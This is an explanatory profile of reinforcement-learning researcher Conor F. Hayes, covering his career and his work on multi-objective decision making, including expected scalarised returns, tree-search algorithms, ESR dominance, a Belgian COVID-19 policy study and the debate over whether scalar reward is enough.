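# Conor F. Hayes: career and research on decisions with several objectives

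## Who is Conor F. Hayes, and where has he worked?

Conor F. Hayes is an artificial intelligence researcher at Cognizant AI Lab, the research group of the IT services company Cognizant, in San Francisco. He earned his doctorate at the University of Galway in Ireland and then worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in California. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error, and most of his papers are about programs that have to pursue several goals at once. Within that area, he specialises in decisions that someone makes only once, such as a patient's choice of treatment, where a good average result is little help if the single attempt goes badly. He has also co-written papers on large language models at Cognizant.

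### Rewards, returns and trade-offs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward, and repeats. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects in one run. In ordinary RL the reward is scalar, meaning that each reward is a single number.

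Many real tasks have more than one objective. In his doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, Hayes (2022) gives the example of a commuter who wants to spend little time and little money getting to work. Driving is much faster than public transport, but the fuel costs more than the fare. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate this example. The last three columns show the total cost of the trip, including the value of the commuter's time at 10, 20 or 50 cents a minute.

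| Way to work | Minutes | Euros | Total at 10c a minute | Total at 20c a minute | Total at 50c a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 50 | 3 | 8.00 | 13.00 | 28.00 |
| Park and ride | 35 | 5 | 8.50 | 12.00 | 22.50 |
| Car | 25 | 9 | 11.50 | 14.00 | 21.50 |
| Taxi | 30 | 20 | 23.00 | 26.00 | 35.00 |

In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent receives a vector reward, with one number for each objective. Here each leg of the journey gives two numbers, the minutes lost and the euros spent, both with a minus sign because the agent maximises. Adding up the legs gives the return, which is also a vector and equals (−25, −9) for the car. In general, the return is v = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward vector at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a trip to work, γ can be 1.

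The taxi is slower and more expensive than the car, so nobody choosing by time and price should take it. The other three options can't be ranked this way. Park and ride is fifteen minutes faster than the bus but costs two euros more, and the car saves another ten minutes for another four euros. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of policies whose results cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

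Choosing among them requires a utility function, which turns a vector of results into one number expressing how much the user values it. A commuter who prices a minute at 10 cents should take the bus, one who prices it at 20 cents should park and ride, and one who prices it at 50 cents should drive. But a utility function need not be a price per minute. Someone who loses an hour's pay for arriving late cares a lot about the fortieth minute and hardly at all about the twentieth. Whether they arrive late depends on the whole journey, not on any single leg. This is why the function has to apply to the accumulated return and not to the reward at each step, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a short overview that Hayes co-wrote.

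If the utility function is fixed and the designer knows it in advance, the agent can learn the one policy that suits it best. Often the designer doesn't know it, or the user's preferences may change, or the user can't express them as a formula. The agent can then learn a set of policies and let the user choose one, and the user can switch later without retraining the agent. Commute times also vary with traffic, so the 25 minutes in the table would be an average, and a commuter with one chance to catch a flight may not care about averages. Hayes focused his doctorate on this problem.

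### Galway, Livermore, Cognizant

Hayes did his doctoral research in the School of Computer Science at the University of Galway, which was called the National University of Ireland Galway until 2022. His thesis is dated October 2022, but the university's repository record gives 13 January 2023. Patrick Mannion, Enda Howley and Diederik Roijers supervised it. Hayes lists nine papers, published or awaiting publication, as sources for some of the thesis material. All three supervisors co-authored every paper, but Hayes is the first author of all nine, which makes them the part of his output that is most clearly his own.

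By October 2024 Hayes was at Lawrence Livermore, his listed affiliation on the title page of the overview by Vamplew and colleagues. By autumn 2025 he was working with Cognizant. He is the third author of a September 2025 paper on evolution strategies, a method that improves a language model by making random changes to it and favoring those that score well. Cognizant's *AI Research Update December* presents the paper as the lab's own work. In April 2026 Cognizant's team page listed him as "Director - Research Scientist" in San Francisco. A UT Austin publication list places the evolution strategies paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Cognizant's *AI Research Updates May 2026* (2026) again credits him on it. No public source mentions a later post.

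Exact dates for these jobs are harder to find. Humantic AI's *Conor Hayes*, a profile on a commercial site for salespeople, lists him as a software engineer at TQS Integration from 2015 to 2018, a master's student in computer science at Galway in 2018–19 and a doctoral student from 2019. According to the profile, he joined Livermore as a postdoctoral researcher in February 2023, became a staff scientist there in August 2024 and moved to Cognizant in June 2025. No first-hand biography confirms any of this, though the later dates fit the papers reasonably well. The Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop's *ALA2023* still listed him at Galway as an organiser of a meeting in May 2023, but calls for papers go out months ahead, so both sources may be right. No public source names his first degree.

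The author in Galway is almost certainly the same person as the authors in Livermore and San Francisco. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, on its page *Conor F. Hayes*, attaches a single ORCID (a permanent identifier for researchers) to at least 19 papers from 2021 to 2025, including the thesis papers, the overview with the Livermore address and the Cognizant work. Databases sometimes merge two people with the same name, but the co-authors also point to one person. Hayes thanks Peter Vamplew as a collaborator in the thesis, and Vamplew led the overview.

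The same school in Galway employs another Conor Hayes, and the middle initial is the quickest way to tell the two apart. According to the University of Galway's staff profile, the other Hayes is a senior lecturer who took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Trinity College Dublin in 2004, has published over 100 articles and works on web science, network analysis and data mining. He once directed Galway's master's programmes in data analytics and in artificial intelligence.

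### The people he works with

Hayes did most of his work on several objectives within a small international group of researchers, based mainly in Galway, Brussels and the Australian state of Victoria. His Galway supervisors were Howley and Mannion. According to the University of Galway, Howley was also the primary supervisor of Mannion's doctorate, on multi-agent RL with several objectives. Mannion co-founded a workshop series on multi-objective decision making, according to his Galway profile. Hayes's connection to Belgium came through his third supervisor, Roijers, who held posts at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht.

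The Brussels group also includes Ann Nowé, Roxana Rădulescu, Mathieu Reymond, Timothy Verstraeten and Willem Röpke. Reymond and Verstraeten each co-wrote three of the nine thesis papers. According to the thesis, Reymond supplied part of the code for a test problem on renewable energy, and Verstraeten helped verify one of the theorems. Many of the same people co-wrote a long practical guide to MORL with Hayes, its first author.

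Peter Vamplew works at Federation University Australia. He describes extending reinforcement learning to conflicting objectives as his main research focus of the last 15 years on his university page, *Vamplew, Peter (Prof)*. He led *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to a well-known argument that a single reward number is enough for intelligence. Hayes is seventh of its twelve authors.

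Hayes had worked with people at both of his later employers before he is known to have joined them. The Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop's 2022 *Call for Papers* lists Hayes, then still in Galway, as an organiser alongside Felipe Leno da Silva of Lawrence Livermore. In 2024 Hayes co-wrote a paper on artificial life and language models with Elliot Meyerson of Cognizant, which appears in the Cognizant lab's list of *Evolutionary AI Research Publications*. The record doesn't show whether either contact led to a job.

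### The Belgian COVID-19 study

The Galway and Brussels groups worked with epidemiologists and statisticians from Antwerp and Hasselt on a problem with a real trade-off. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) examines how Belgium might have left its first lockdown. Hayes is second of eleven authors. The learning method comes from an earlier paper by Reymond, Eugenio Bargiacchi and Nowé, so the study is better evidence of how these researchers work together than of Hayes's own research programme.

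The two objectives were to keep infections or hospital admissions low and to limit the burden on society, which the team measured by the social contacts that people missed. The team used an epidemic model that Steven Abrams and others had fitted to Belgian hospital and antibody data, and that had informed policy makers during the epidemic. It divides the population into ten age groups and moves people between compartments: susceptible, exposed, infectious with or without symptoms, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The speed at which the virus spreads depends on tables of how often the age groups meet at home, at work, on transport, at school, at leisure and elsewhere.

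Each simulation runs from 1 March to 31 August 2020. A lockdown on 14 March cuts work and transport contacts to 20% of normal, leisure contacts to 10% and school contacts to zero. From 4 May, the agent chooses each week what shares of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow, as three numbers between 0 and 1. It then receives a vector reward of two numbers, one for the epidemic and one for the missed contacts. Schools stay shut in July and August whatever the agent chooses.

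The team set out to learn the whole Pareto front because they did not want to fix in advance how many missed contacts one hospital admission is worth. Their method, Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), stores every policy in a single neural network, which takes the current state, a desired return and the number of weeks left, and outputs an action. After each simulated run, the program calculates the return that followed each action and trains the network to choose that action when given the same state, return and time left. The improved network then generates better runs for further training. To use PCN, a decision maker picks a target number of admissions and lost contacts, and after each week the program subtracts what has already happened from the target. The original PCN could only choose from a list of separate actions. For this study, the team extended it to actions on a continuous scale.

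For comparison, the team ran 100 fixed policies, each holding restrictions at one level throughout. PCN's policies beat almost all of them. At some intermediate levels of social burden, they avoided more than 20,000 additional hospital admissions for the same loss of contacts. The team also computed the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a set of policies matches or beats. PCN scored 0.679 and the fixed policies 0.6. A constant level of restriction cannot respond to the epidemic, so a good part of PCN's advantage must come from timing. The individual PCN policies support this, since even the strictest one starts reopening work and leisure at the end of July, when the simulated epidemic has mostly faded.

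PCN assumes that repeating an action in the same state brings the same result, which is not true of a real epidemic. The team therefore also trained it on a version of the model with random variation. The hypervolume hardly changed, at 0.674, but the worst gaps in the set of policies grew. On a second measure, the average distance from the best known trade-offs, PCN did far better than the fixed policies (0.010 against 0.058). This result deserves less weight because the true Pareto front is unknown. The team used the best policies from all their runs as a stand-in, and most of those came from PCN itself.

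At the strict end of the front, where reducing hospital admissions took priority over everything else, each person lost more than a thousand social contacts over four months. The authors treat missed contacts as a rough proxy for lost quality of life and suggest a proper economic evaluation as a next step.

Some of the policies trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections began to climb again in late summer, but admissions lag behind infections and the simulation stopped on 31 August, so the totals left out most of the damage and still looked good. PCN also found policies with similar totals that did not lift restrictions early. A decision maker who compared only the two totals for each policy could not have told them apart, and the authors conclude that experts need to examine how a policy behaves before anyone relies on it.

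## What did his doctoral research find about decisions made only once?

Hayes found that the policy with the best average results can be the wrong one for somebody who will use it only once, and that averages don't contain enough information to find the right one. He built two planning algorithms for users who can state their preferences in advance. He also developed a theory of which policies are worth keeping when users can't do this, and based three more algorithms on it. The theory covers a narrower range of preferences than the one given in some of its definitions.

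### Averaging first or last

There are two ways to apply a utility function u to uncertain returns. Scalarised expected returns (SER) applies u to the average return, so a policy's score is u(E[R]), where R is the return vector of one run and E is the average over all possible runs. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies u to each possible return and then averages the results, so the score is E[u(R)].

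In his thesis, Hayes illustrates the difference with a power plant. If regulators cap its emissions over a year, clean days make up for dirty ones, and the operator can judge a daily policy by its average. If they fine the plant for every day above a limit, a clean day doesn't cancel an earlier fine, so ESR is the right criterion. The same is true for the patient who chooses a treatment only once.

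Suppose the patient has two objectives, effectiveness x and comfort y, and utility u(x, y) = xy. A treatment that fails completely on either objective is then worthless. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Return of one run | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) or (0, 10), equal chance | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| B | always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| C | always (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 |

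Policy A ranks above B under SER but below it under ESR. SER favours A for its average of (5, 5), which no patient ever gets. Policies A and C have the same average but ESR scores of 0 and 25, so a method that stores only averages cannot rank policies under ESR.

ESR doesn't always rank the safer option higher, though. In an example from the thesis, the utility function is u = x² + y² and there are two lotteries. The first pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance, and the second pays (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first, steadier lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02. The second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring gives the rare 10 a lot of weight.

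With a linear utility function, the two criteria always agree. Other researchers had already named the ESR criterion and shown that it can change the best policy when several agents interact. Hayes's lottery example, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, shows that the same is true for a single agent. This is his reason for building separate algorithms.

### Why the agent has to remember

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward plus the value of whatever follows. This lets an agent ignore the past, since rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option. A nonlinear utility function breaks the split. If R⁻ is the reward collected so far and R⁺ the reward still to come, then in general

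max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)],

where the maximum is over policies.

With u = xy again, an agent that has collected (4, 0) might be able to add either (3, 0) or (0, 2). Each option has a utility of 0 on its own. Added to what the agent already has, they give (7, 0), with a utility of 0, and (4, 2), with a utility of 8, so (0, 2) is the right choice. If the agent had collected (0, 4) instead, the totals would be (3, 4), with a utility of 12, and (0, 6), with a utility of 0, so (3, 0) would be the right choice. The agent must therefore add past and future reward before applying u, and treat the past reward as part of its current state.

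Vamplew and Foale pointed out a practical drawback of this in 2026. An agent whose choices depend on the rewards it has already received still needs rewards after deployment, while an ordinary agent needs them only for training. If a treatment planner worked this way, somebody would have to keep measuring effectiveness and side effects during treatment.

### Two tree searches for known preferences

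Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present two algorithms for a known, nonlinear u. Both use a simulator to build a tree of possible futures before each real action. The simpler one, NLU-MCTS (the first three letters stand for "nonlinear utility"), repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program moves down the tree from the present situation. At each decision it picks the action with the highest v/n + C√(ln N / n). Here v is the total utility of earlier simulations that took this action, n is their number, N is the number of visits to the decision, and C is a constant, set to √2. The first term favours actions that have done well and the second favours actions it has rarely tried. After each action, the program draws an outcome from the simulator.
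2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a decision with untried actions, it tries one at random and adds the action and its outcome to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there it acts at random until the episode ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the simulated reward R⁺ to the real reward R⁻, applies u to the sum, and adds the result to v for every action on the path.

After a set number of rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest v/n, adds the real reward to R⁻ and plans again. The important change from ordinary tree search is that, in the last step, the program records the utility of the whole episode instead of the reward still to come.

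The other algorithm, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS), explores differently. The average v/n doesn't show how reliable it is, so DMCTS replaces it with J pairs of numbers, α and β, which all start at 1. After each simulation, the program flips a coin for each pair. On heads it adds the utility to α and 1 to β, and on tails it leaves the pair unchanged. Each ratio α/β is therefore roughly the average utility over a different random half of the simulations. The ratios vary widely after a few simulations and converge after many. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and it approximates a posterior, a probability distribution for the action's expected utility given the evidence so far.

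DMCTS uses the posterior for Thompson sampling. For each available action, it picks one of the J pairs at random, then follows the action whose pair has the highest ratio. An action with an uncertain value sometimes draws a high ratio and gets another try, while a clearly bad one almost never does. In a randomly generated test problem with 20 states, DMCTS explored too little with one or two pairs, did much better with 100, and did not improve further with 500 or 1,000. Computing time grows in proportion to J.

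### How well the tree searches did

Hayes and colleagues compared both algorithms with two existing ones. Expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), by Roijers and others, was the leading method for ESR and already added past and future rewards before applying u. C51 learns a distribution of future returns and had done very well on Atari games, but it does not use past rewards.

In the Fishwood problem, an agent has 13 steps, each spent either at a river, where it catches a fish with probability 0.25, or in a wood, where it finds a piece of wood with probability 0.65. Cooking a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility u is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces, rounded down. With two pieces in hand and five steps left, the agent should go fishing, which gives it about a 76% chance of a meal. DMCTS did best, followed by NLU-MCTS, EUPG and C51. The experimenters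 applied u to each separate reward, and a fish without wood or wood without a fish has a utility of zero. C51 therefore learned only from zeros, which makes EUPG the more meaningful comparison.

The larger test was a power grid with nine fossil-fuel generators and a wind turbine, which must meet a city's demand for 24 hours. A storm in the last nine hours can raise or lower the turbine's output by a quarter. The agent controls one generator, and the utility function u multiplies cost, emissions and penalties for breaking operating limits. DMCTS reached an average utility of −1.54 × 10²¹, EUPG −1.75 × 10²¹ and NLU-MCTS −1.80 × 10²¹. DMCTS beat EUPG by 12%, but NLU-MCTS did slightly worse than EUPG. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that both new algorithms outperform the state of the art.

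All the algorithms got the same number of simulated runs per step, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. The comparison still favours tree search because it plans with a model of the environment, while EUPG and C51 learn without one. The new algorithms also kept their search trees between episodes.

Two further tests give less evidence of DMCTS's absolute performance. In a problem with a single objective and risky rewards, DMCTS beat NLU-MCTS with both a risk-seeking and a risk-averse utility function, but the test included no outside method. DMCTS also settled on stable policies for four other utility functions in Fishwood. The paper scales the results for each function between DMCTS's own worst and best, so they don't show how close it came to the optimum.

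### When nobody knows the utility function

DMCTS can't help a user who hasn't decided what matters. Despite its name, it stores uncertainty about average utility, not the range of outcomes a patient might face. For policy A with u = xy, it would learn that the utility is zero and keep no record of the 10s. A user who will decide later needs the full distribution of returns for every policy worth considering, and a rule for discarding the other policies.

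Economists have such a rule for results that are single numbers. X first-order stochastically dominates Y if, for every threshold z, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed z (P(X > z) ≥ P(Y > z)). This is the same as F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z), where F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a result at or below z. If X dominates Y, everyone who prefers more to less expects at least as much utility from X as from Y.

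*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) extends the rule to vectors. F(v) becomes the probability that a return is at or below v on every objective at once. X ESR-dominates Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates. Among the three treatments above, C dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, so the user would choose between A and C. A user with u = xy would prefer C, while one with u = x² + y² would prefer A, which scores 100 against C's 50.

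The proof covers two objectives, with non-negative returns and utilities. The utility function must not decrease in either objective, and it must satisfy ∂²u/∂x∂y ≤ 0, so an extra unit of x is worth no more when y is high than when y is low. Non-negativity is a mild requirement for bounded problems, because adding a constant satisfies it. The cross-derivative condition excludes common preferences such as u = xy, whose cross-derivative is 1. For more than two objectives, Hayes and colleagues rely on other researchers' proofs of the underlying dominance result.

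The paper's later definitions drop this condition and refer to all monotonically increasing utility functions. A fourth policy, D, which returns (0, 0) or (10, 10) with equal chance, shows why that is too broad. A's cumulative distribution is never above D's, and at (0, 0) A's is 0 while D's is one half, so A ESR-dominates D. Yet for a patient with u = xy, expected utility is 50 under D and 0 under A. The paper also gives an alternative test, which compares the chances of getting a return better than v, and treats the two tests as interchangeable. But A doesn't dominate D on the alternative test, because D has an even chance of beating (5, 5) on both objectives and A has none.

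### From the theory to algorithms

The thesis applies ESR dominance in three settings. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and the choice has no later consequences, the algorithm counts how often each option produced each return vector and compares the resulting distributions, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried. For sequential decisions, Hayes modifies value iteration, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The modified algorithm keeps a set of return distributions for each state instead of one average, and deletes the dominated ones at every pass. In coordination graphs, where each agent's payoff depends on a few neighbours, the algorithm removes agents one at a time and keeps the undominated distributions for every combination of their neighbours' actions.

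A made-up vaccine problem shows what the bandit algorithm can add. A traveller must take one of five vaccines, each with uncertain ratings from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. Two of the five are in the ESR set:

| Vaccine | Possible (safety, effectiveness) ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% (2, 0); 5% (2, 1); 10% (3, 2); 80% (4, 2) | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 3 | 10% (1, 0); 10% (1, 3); 20% (3, 4); 60% (5, 4) | (3.8, 3.5) |

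Vaccine 3 has the better average on both objectives, so a Pareto front built from averages would contain only vaccine 3. But it has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's rating is never below 2. A traveller who can't accept a rating of 1 should take vaccine 1, which a list based on averages would leave out. The algorithm found both vaccines in this test, but it needed about 120,000 simulated vaccinations to match their distributions closely. It was also given the number of vaccines in the ESR set, two, in advance, because its exploration formula uses that number.

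The sequential algorithm produced a similar result in Space Traders, a small benchmark about delivering cargo past pirates. Six of the nine policies were in the ESR set, and one of those six was not on the Pareto front. For eight agents with four actions each, the coordination-graph algorithm reduced 65,536 joint actions to 156, still a lot for a person to compare. Hayes suggests showing users the averages first and the full distributions only for the options that interest them.

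The first limitation the thesis lists is its use of categorical distributions, which are grids of possible returns fixed in advance. These grids grow quickly with the number of objectives. One test with four objectives and 25 values for each needs 390,625 cells per distribution. The thesis also lists the restriction to discrete states and actions, the benchmarks and evaluation metrics, and the computational analysis. The metric Hayes devised for the bandit tests works only if the experimenter already knows the correct ESR set, so it cannot be used on most problems of practical interest.

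### The distributional undominated set

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), led by Willem Röpke with Hayes as second of six authors, revised the rule for discarding policies. Under its criterion, distributional dominance, a policy is discarded if another policy first-order stochastically dominates it and is also strictly better on at least one objective taken by itself. The remaining policies form the distributional undominated set.

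With this change, policy A no longer eliminates policy D, because on each objective taken separately both give 0 or 10 with equal chance. Röpke and colleagues also prove that the new set always contains the whole Pareto front, so a decision maker can compute one set and use it under either SER or ESR.

For ESR, the paper's guarantee applies to users who are "multivariate risk-averse", the same condition on the cross-derivative as before. Such a user would rather be sure of one good result and one bad one, as in A, than risk two bad ones, as in D. For other users, the set can still leave out the best policy. If A gave 11 instead of 10, it would eliminate D again, and the patient with u = xy would lose the better treatment. The guarantee doesn't cover the paper's own opening example, a patient whose utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort.

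A set that serves both criteria can become very large. Röpke and colleagues therefore defined a smaller one, the convex distributional undominated set, by also removing any policy that a probabilistic mixture of the others dominates. It keeps every policy that is optimal for a multivariate risk-averse user under ESR, but it may not contain the whole Pareto front. To find the policies, they extended Pareto Q-learning, an existing algorithm that learns sets of average returns, to learn sets of return distributions.

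## Why do he and his co-authors think one reward number is not enough?

Hayes and his co-authors give three main reasons. Some preferences don't fit into a single reward number, engineers struggle to choose the right number even when one exists, and an agent that pursues one number without limit could be dangerous. The second reason has the best support. Whether one number can represent a preference depends on how the user treats chance and on what the agent remembers, and the argument about danger rests on thought experiments.

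### The case against hand-tuned weights

Engineers with several objectives usually add them up into one reward. For a reservoir, they might give the agent points for generating electricity, subtract points when farmers go short of water and subtract many more for a flood. Then they train the agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train it again. Hayes, Roxana Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise this routine in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*. The guide has 18 authors, with Hayes and Rădulescu contributing equally, and it appeared in a journal in 2022.

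They have five objections. Engineers try only a few of the possible weightings and stop when the agent behaves acceptably, which may be far from the best it could do. Engineers also make trade-offs that others should make. For example, a government should decide how much flood risk to accept in exchange for more electricity. The finished agent gives poor explanations. Someone has to retrain it when preferences change. Finally, some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

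The guide compares two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly without losing much torque, as evidence that engineers can stop hand-tuning a reward too early. The engineers in the earlier study got acceptable results with one scalar reward. A later team tried several utility functions and found better policies. A longer search over scalar rewards might have found them too, so the comparison is better evidence about how people tune rewards than about what a scalar reward can do.

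Suppose a household robot has to explain why it broke a vase. If it learned from a single reward number, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

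### Policies that no weighting finds

Suppose an agent can choose between three policies whose results on two objectives are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If an engineer gives the first objective a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second a weight of 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme policies always scores 5 or more, and (4, 4) never scores highest. Yet a user who cares only about the worse of the two objectives, with u(x, y) = min(x, y), gets a utility of 4 from (4, 4) and 0 from the others.

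In his thesis, Hayes illustrates the same problem with Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure while trying to save fuel. Several policies on its Pareto front cannot be reached with any choice of weights.

An agent that may act at random can sometimes get around this. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that if random policies are allowed, the policies that weighted sums find are enough to construct the rest of the Pareto front. But this coin toss is policy A from the treatment example. It helps only a user who cares about averages, so weighted sums fail most clearly in the one-off decisions that Hayes studied. Patients would probably also object to a coin toss between medicines.

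### Starting from the user

The guide's alternative has five steps:

1. The designers collect what they know about the user's utility function, including whether it applies to single runs or to averages.
2. They decide whether the policy may act at random.
3. From these answers, they work out what kind of solution they need.
4. They choose or design an algorithm that produces it.
5. If the algorithm produces several policies, they design a way for the user to pick one.

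For example, someone who trades goods at market prices has a linear utility function, so the agent needs only the policies that are best at some set of prices. Earlier researchers often assumed they needed the whole Pareto front, which can take far longer to compute and includes policies the user would never choose.

The guide describes six scenarios that call for this approach. The first three in the table come from a 2013 survey by Diederik Roijers and others, and the guide adds the rest.

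| Scenario | The user's preferences | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | Become explicit only after training | A set of policies |
| Decision support | Hard to state, but the user can choose between policies | A set of policies |
| Known utility function | Explicit before training | One policy |
| Interactive decision support | The agent learns them by asking during training | One policy |
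| Dynamic utility function | Change over time | A set of policies |
| Review and adjust | Uncertain and may change; an objective may be missing | A set of policies that the user can revisit |

In the review-and-adjust scenario, the user picks a policy, reviews the choice before running it and can switch to another. The review can also lead people to change the problem. In the guide's example, an agent controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as one objective. After training, people look at a map of the pollution its policies would cause and notice high levels around a school. They then split the objective in two, one for overall pollution and one for pollution in sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

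This example also shows that users can switch policies without retraining only as long as the objectives stay the same. Once they discover a missing objective, the agent has to learn about it.

### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who all worked at DeepMind, take a very different view of scalar rewards in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. AlphaZero, a program that received rewards only for winning or losing, learned openings and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

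Silver and colleagues treat a reward as a single number, and argue that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They class multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and they say solutions to such problems don't usually generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply that Hayes co-signed, Vamplew and colleagues argue instead that vector rewards are more general. A scalar is a vector of length one, so an agent built for vector rewards can also handle a scalar, while an agent built for scalars can't handle a longer vector. This is correct but settles little, because the scalar problem would be just as general if engineers could turn every utility function over a vector into a scalar reward.

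In the reply, Hayes and his co-authors concede that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for agents to develop a language. They doubt that it accounts for the way people use language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether pursuing some reward would produce intelligence. In a footnote, they distinguish this question from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent all goals. An agent might become intelligent by pursuing a simple scalar reward even if no scalar could express what its users want.

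### What one number can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a scalar is enough to express a goal. They look at Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience. They prove that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** the user can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
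- **Transitivity:** a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the user prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of the user's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The event can weaken the preference or cancel it, but can't reverse it.

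The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. A user who puts safety strictly above speed violates continuity, because for them no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny extra chance of an accident. Vamplew and colleagues say that a scalar can't represent this kind of ranking, which is called lexicographic.

Hayes's criterion, ESR, maximises an expected utility, so it satisfies all four standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a scalar reward always exists in such cases if it may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the resulting change in utility, and it is usually not Markov. In the earlier example with u = xy, the rewards already collected reversed the agent's preference between two further rewards, which violates temporal γ-indifference.

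Hayes's tree searches get around this by keeping track of past rewards and maximising a single number, the utility of the whole episode. So one number is enough for one-off decisions with a known utility function, provided that the agent tracks the separate objectives to calculate it. In the guide, Hayes and colleagues grant that the rewards can be converted to a scalar when the utility function is known, but warn that the resulting problem can be intractable.

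SER, which averages first, causes a more serious problem. A user who judges average results by the worse objective is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), since both score 0. Mixing each half and half with (0, 10) gives averages of (5, 5), which scores 5, and (0, 10), which still scores 0. The user now prefers the first mixture, which violates independence, so no scalar reward ranks all prospects as this user does, even if the agent remembers everything. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of violation when a user sets a limit on an average. An option that breaks the limit on its own can become the better choice once the user mixes it with one well within the limit.

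A single reward number may still work if the designers redefine what counts as one run. The operator of a power plant with an annual emissions limit could treat the whole year as one run and reward the agent in December for the year's totals. But the agent would then get only one reward for 365 days of decisions, which would make learning much harder.

Bowling and colleagues also cite Shuwa Miura's 2022 result that vector Markov rewards can express more preferences than scalar ones. They add that the extra preferences violate at least one of the axioms. How much this counts against vector rewards depends on whether rationality requires the axioms. The plant's operator violates independence when choosing between daily policies, but caring about the annual total is hardly irrational.

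Other formal results also give each side only partial support. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, such as taking different actions in two states when it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. They also give efficient algorithms that find a reward whenever one exists. Two of the paper's seven authors, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an agent's objective, including multi-objective RL. They find many pairs of methods in which each can express objectives that the other can't, and argue that none of the 17 can both express everything the others can and be straightforward to optimise.

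### What is easier to specify

The practical argument for vector rewards is stronger. An agent that receives only the total reward can't recover the reward for each objective. If it receives them separately, it can follow one policy while learning what would be best under other trade-offs, and switch when the user's preferences change. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that designers will usually find it easier to write down several rewards than one number that captures everything. The user then has to choose among the resulting policies, which the Belgian COVID-19 study showed can be hard.

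The reply also draws on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and relief from pain. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. Hayes and his co-authors argue that dopamine isn't a general reward signal, because it responds to rewards that are better than expected. One brain region may put different goals on a common scale, but the value of each goal changes with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

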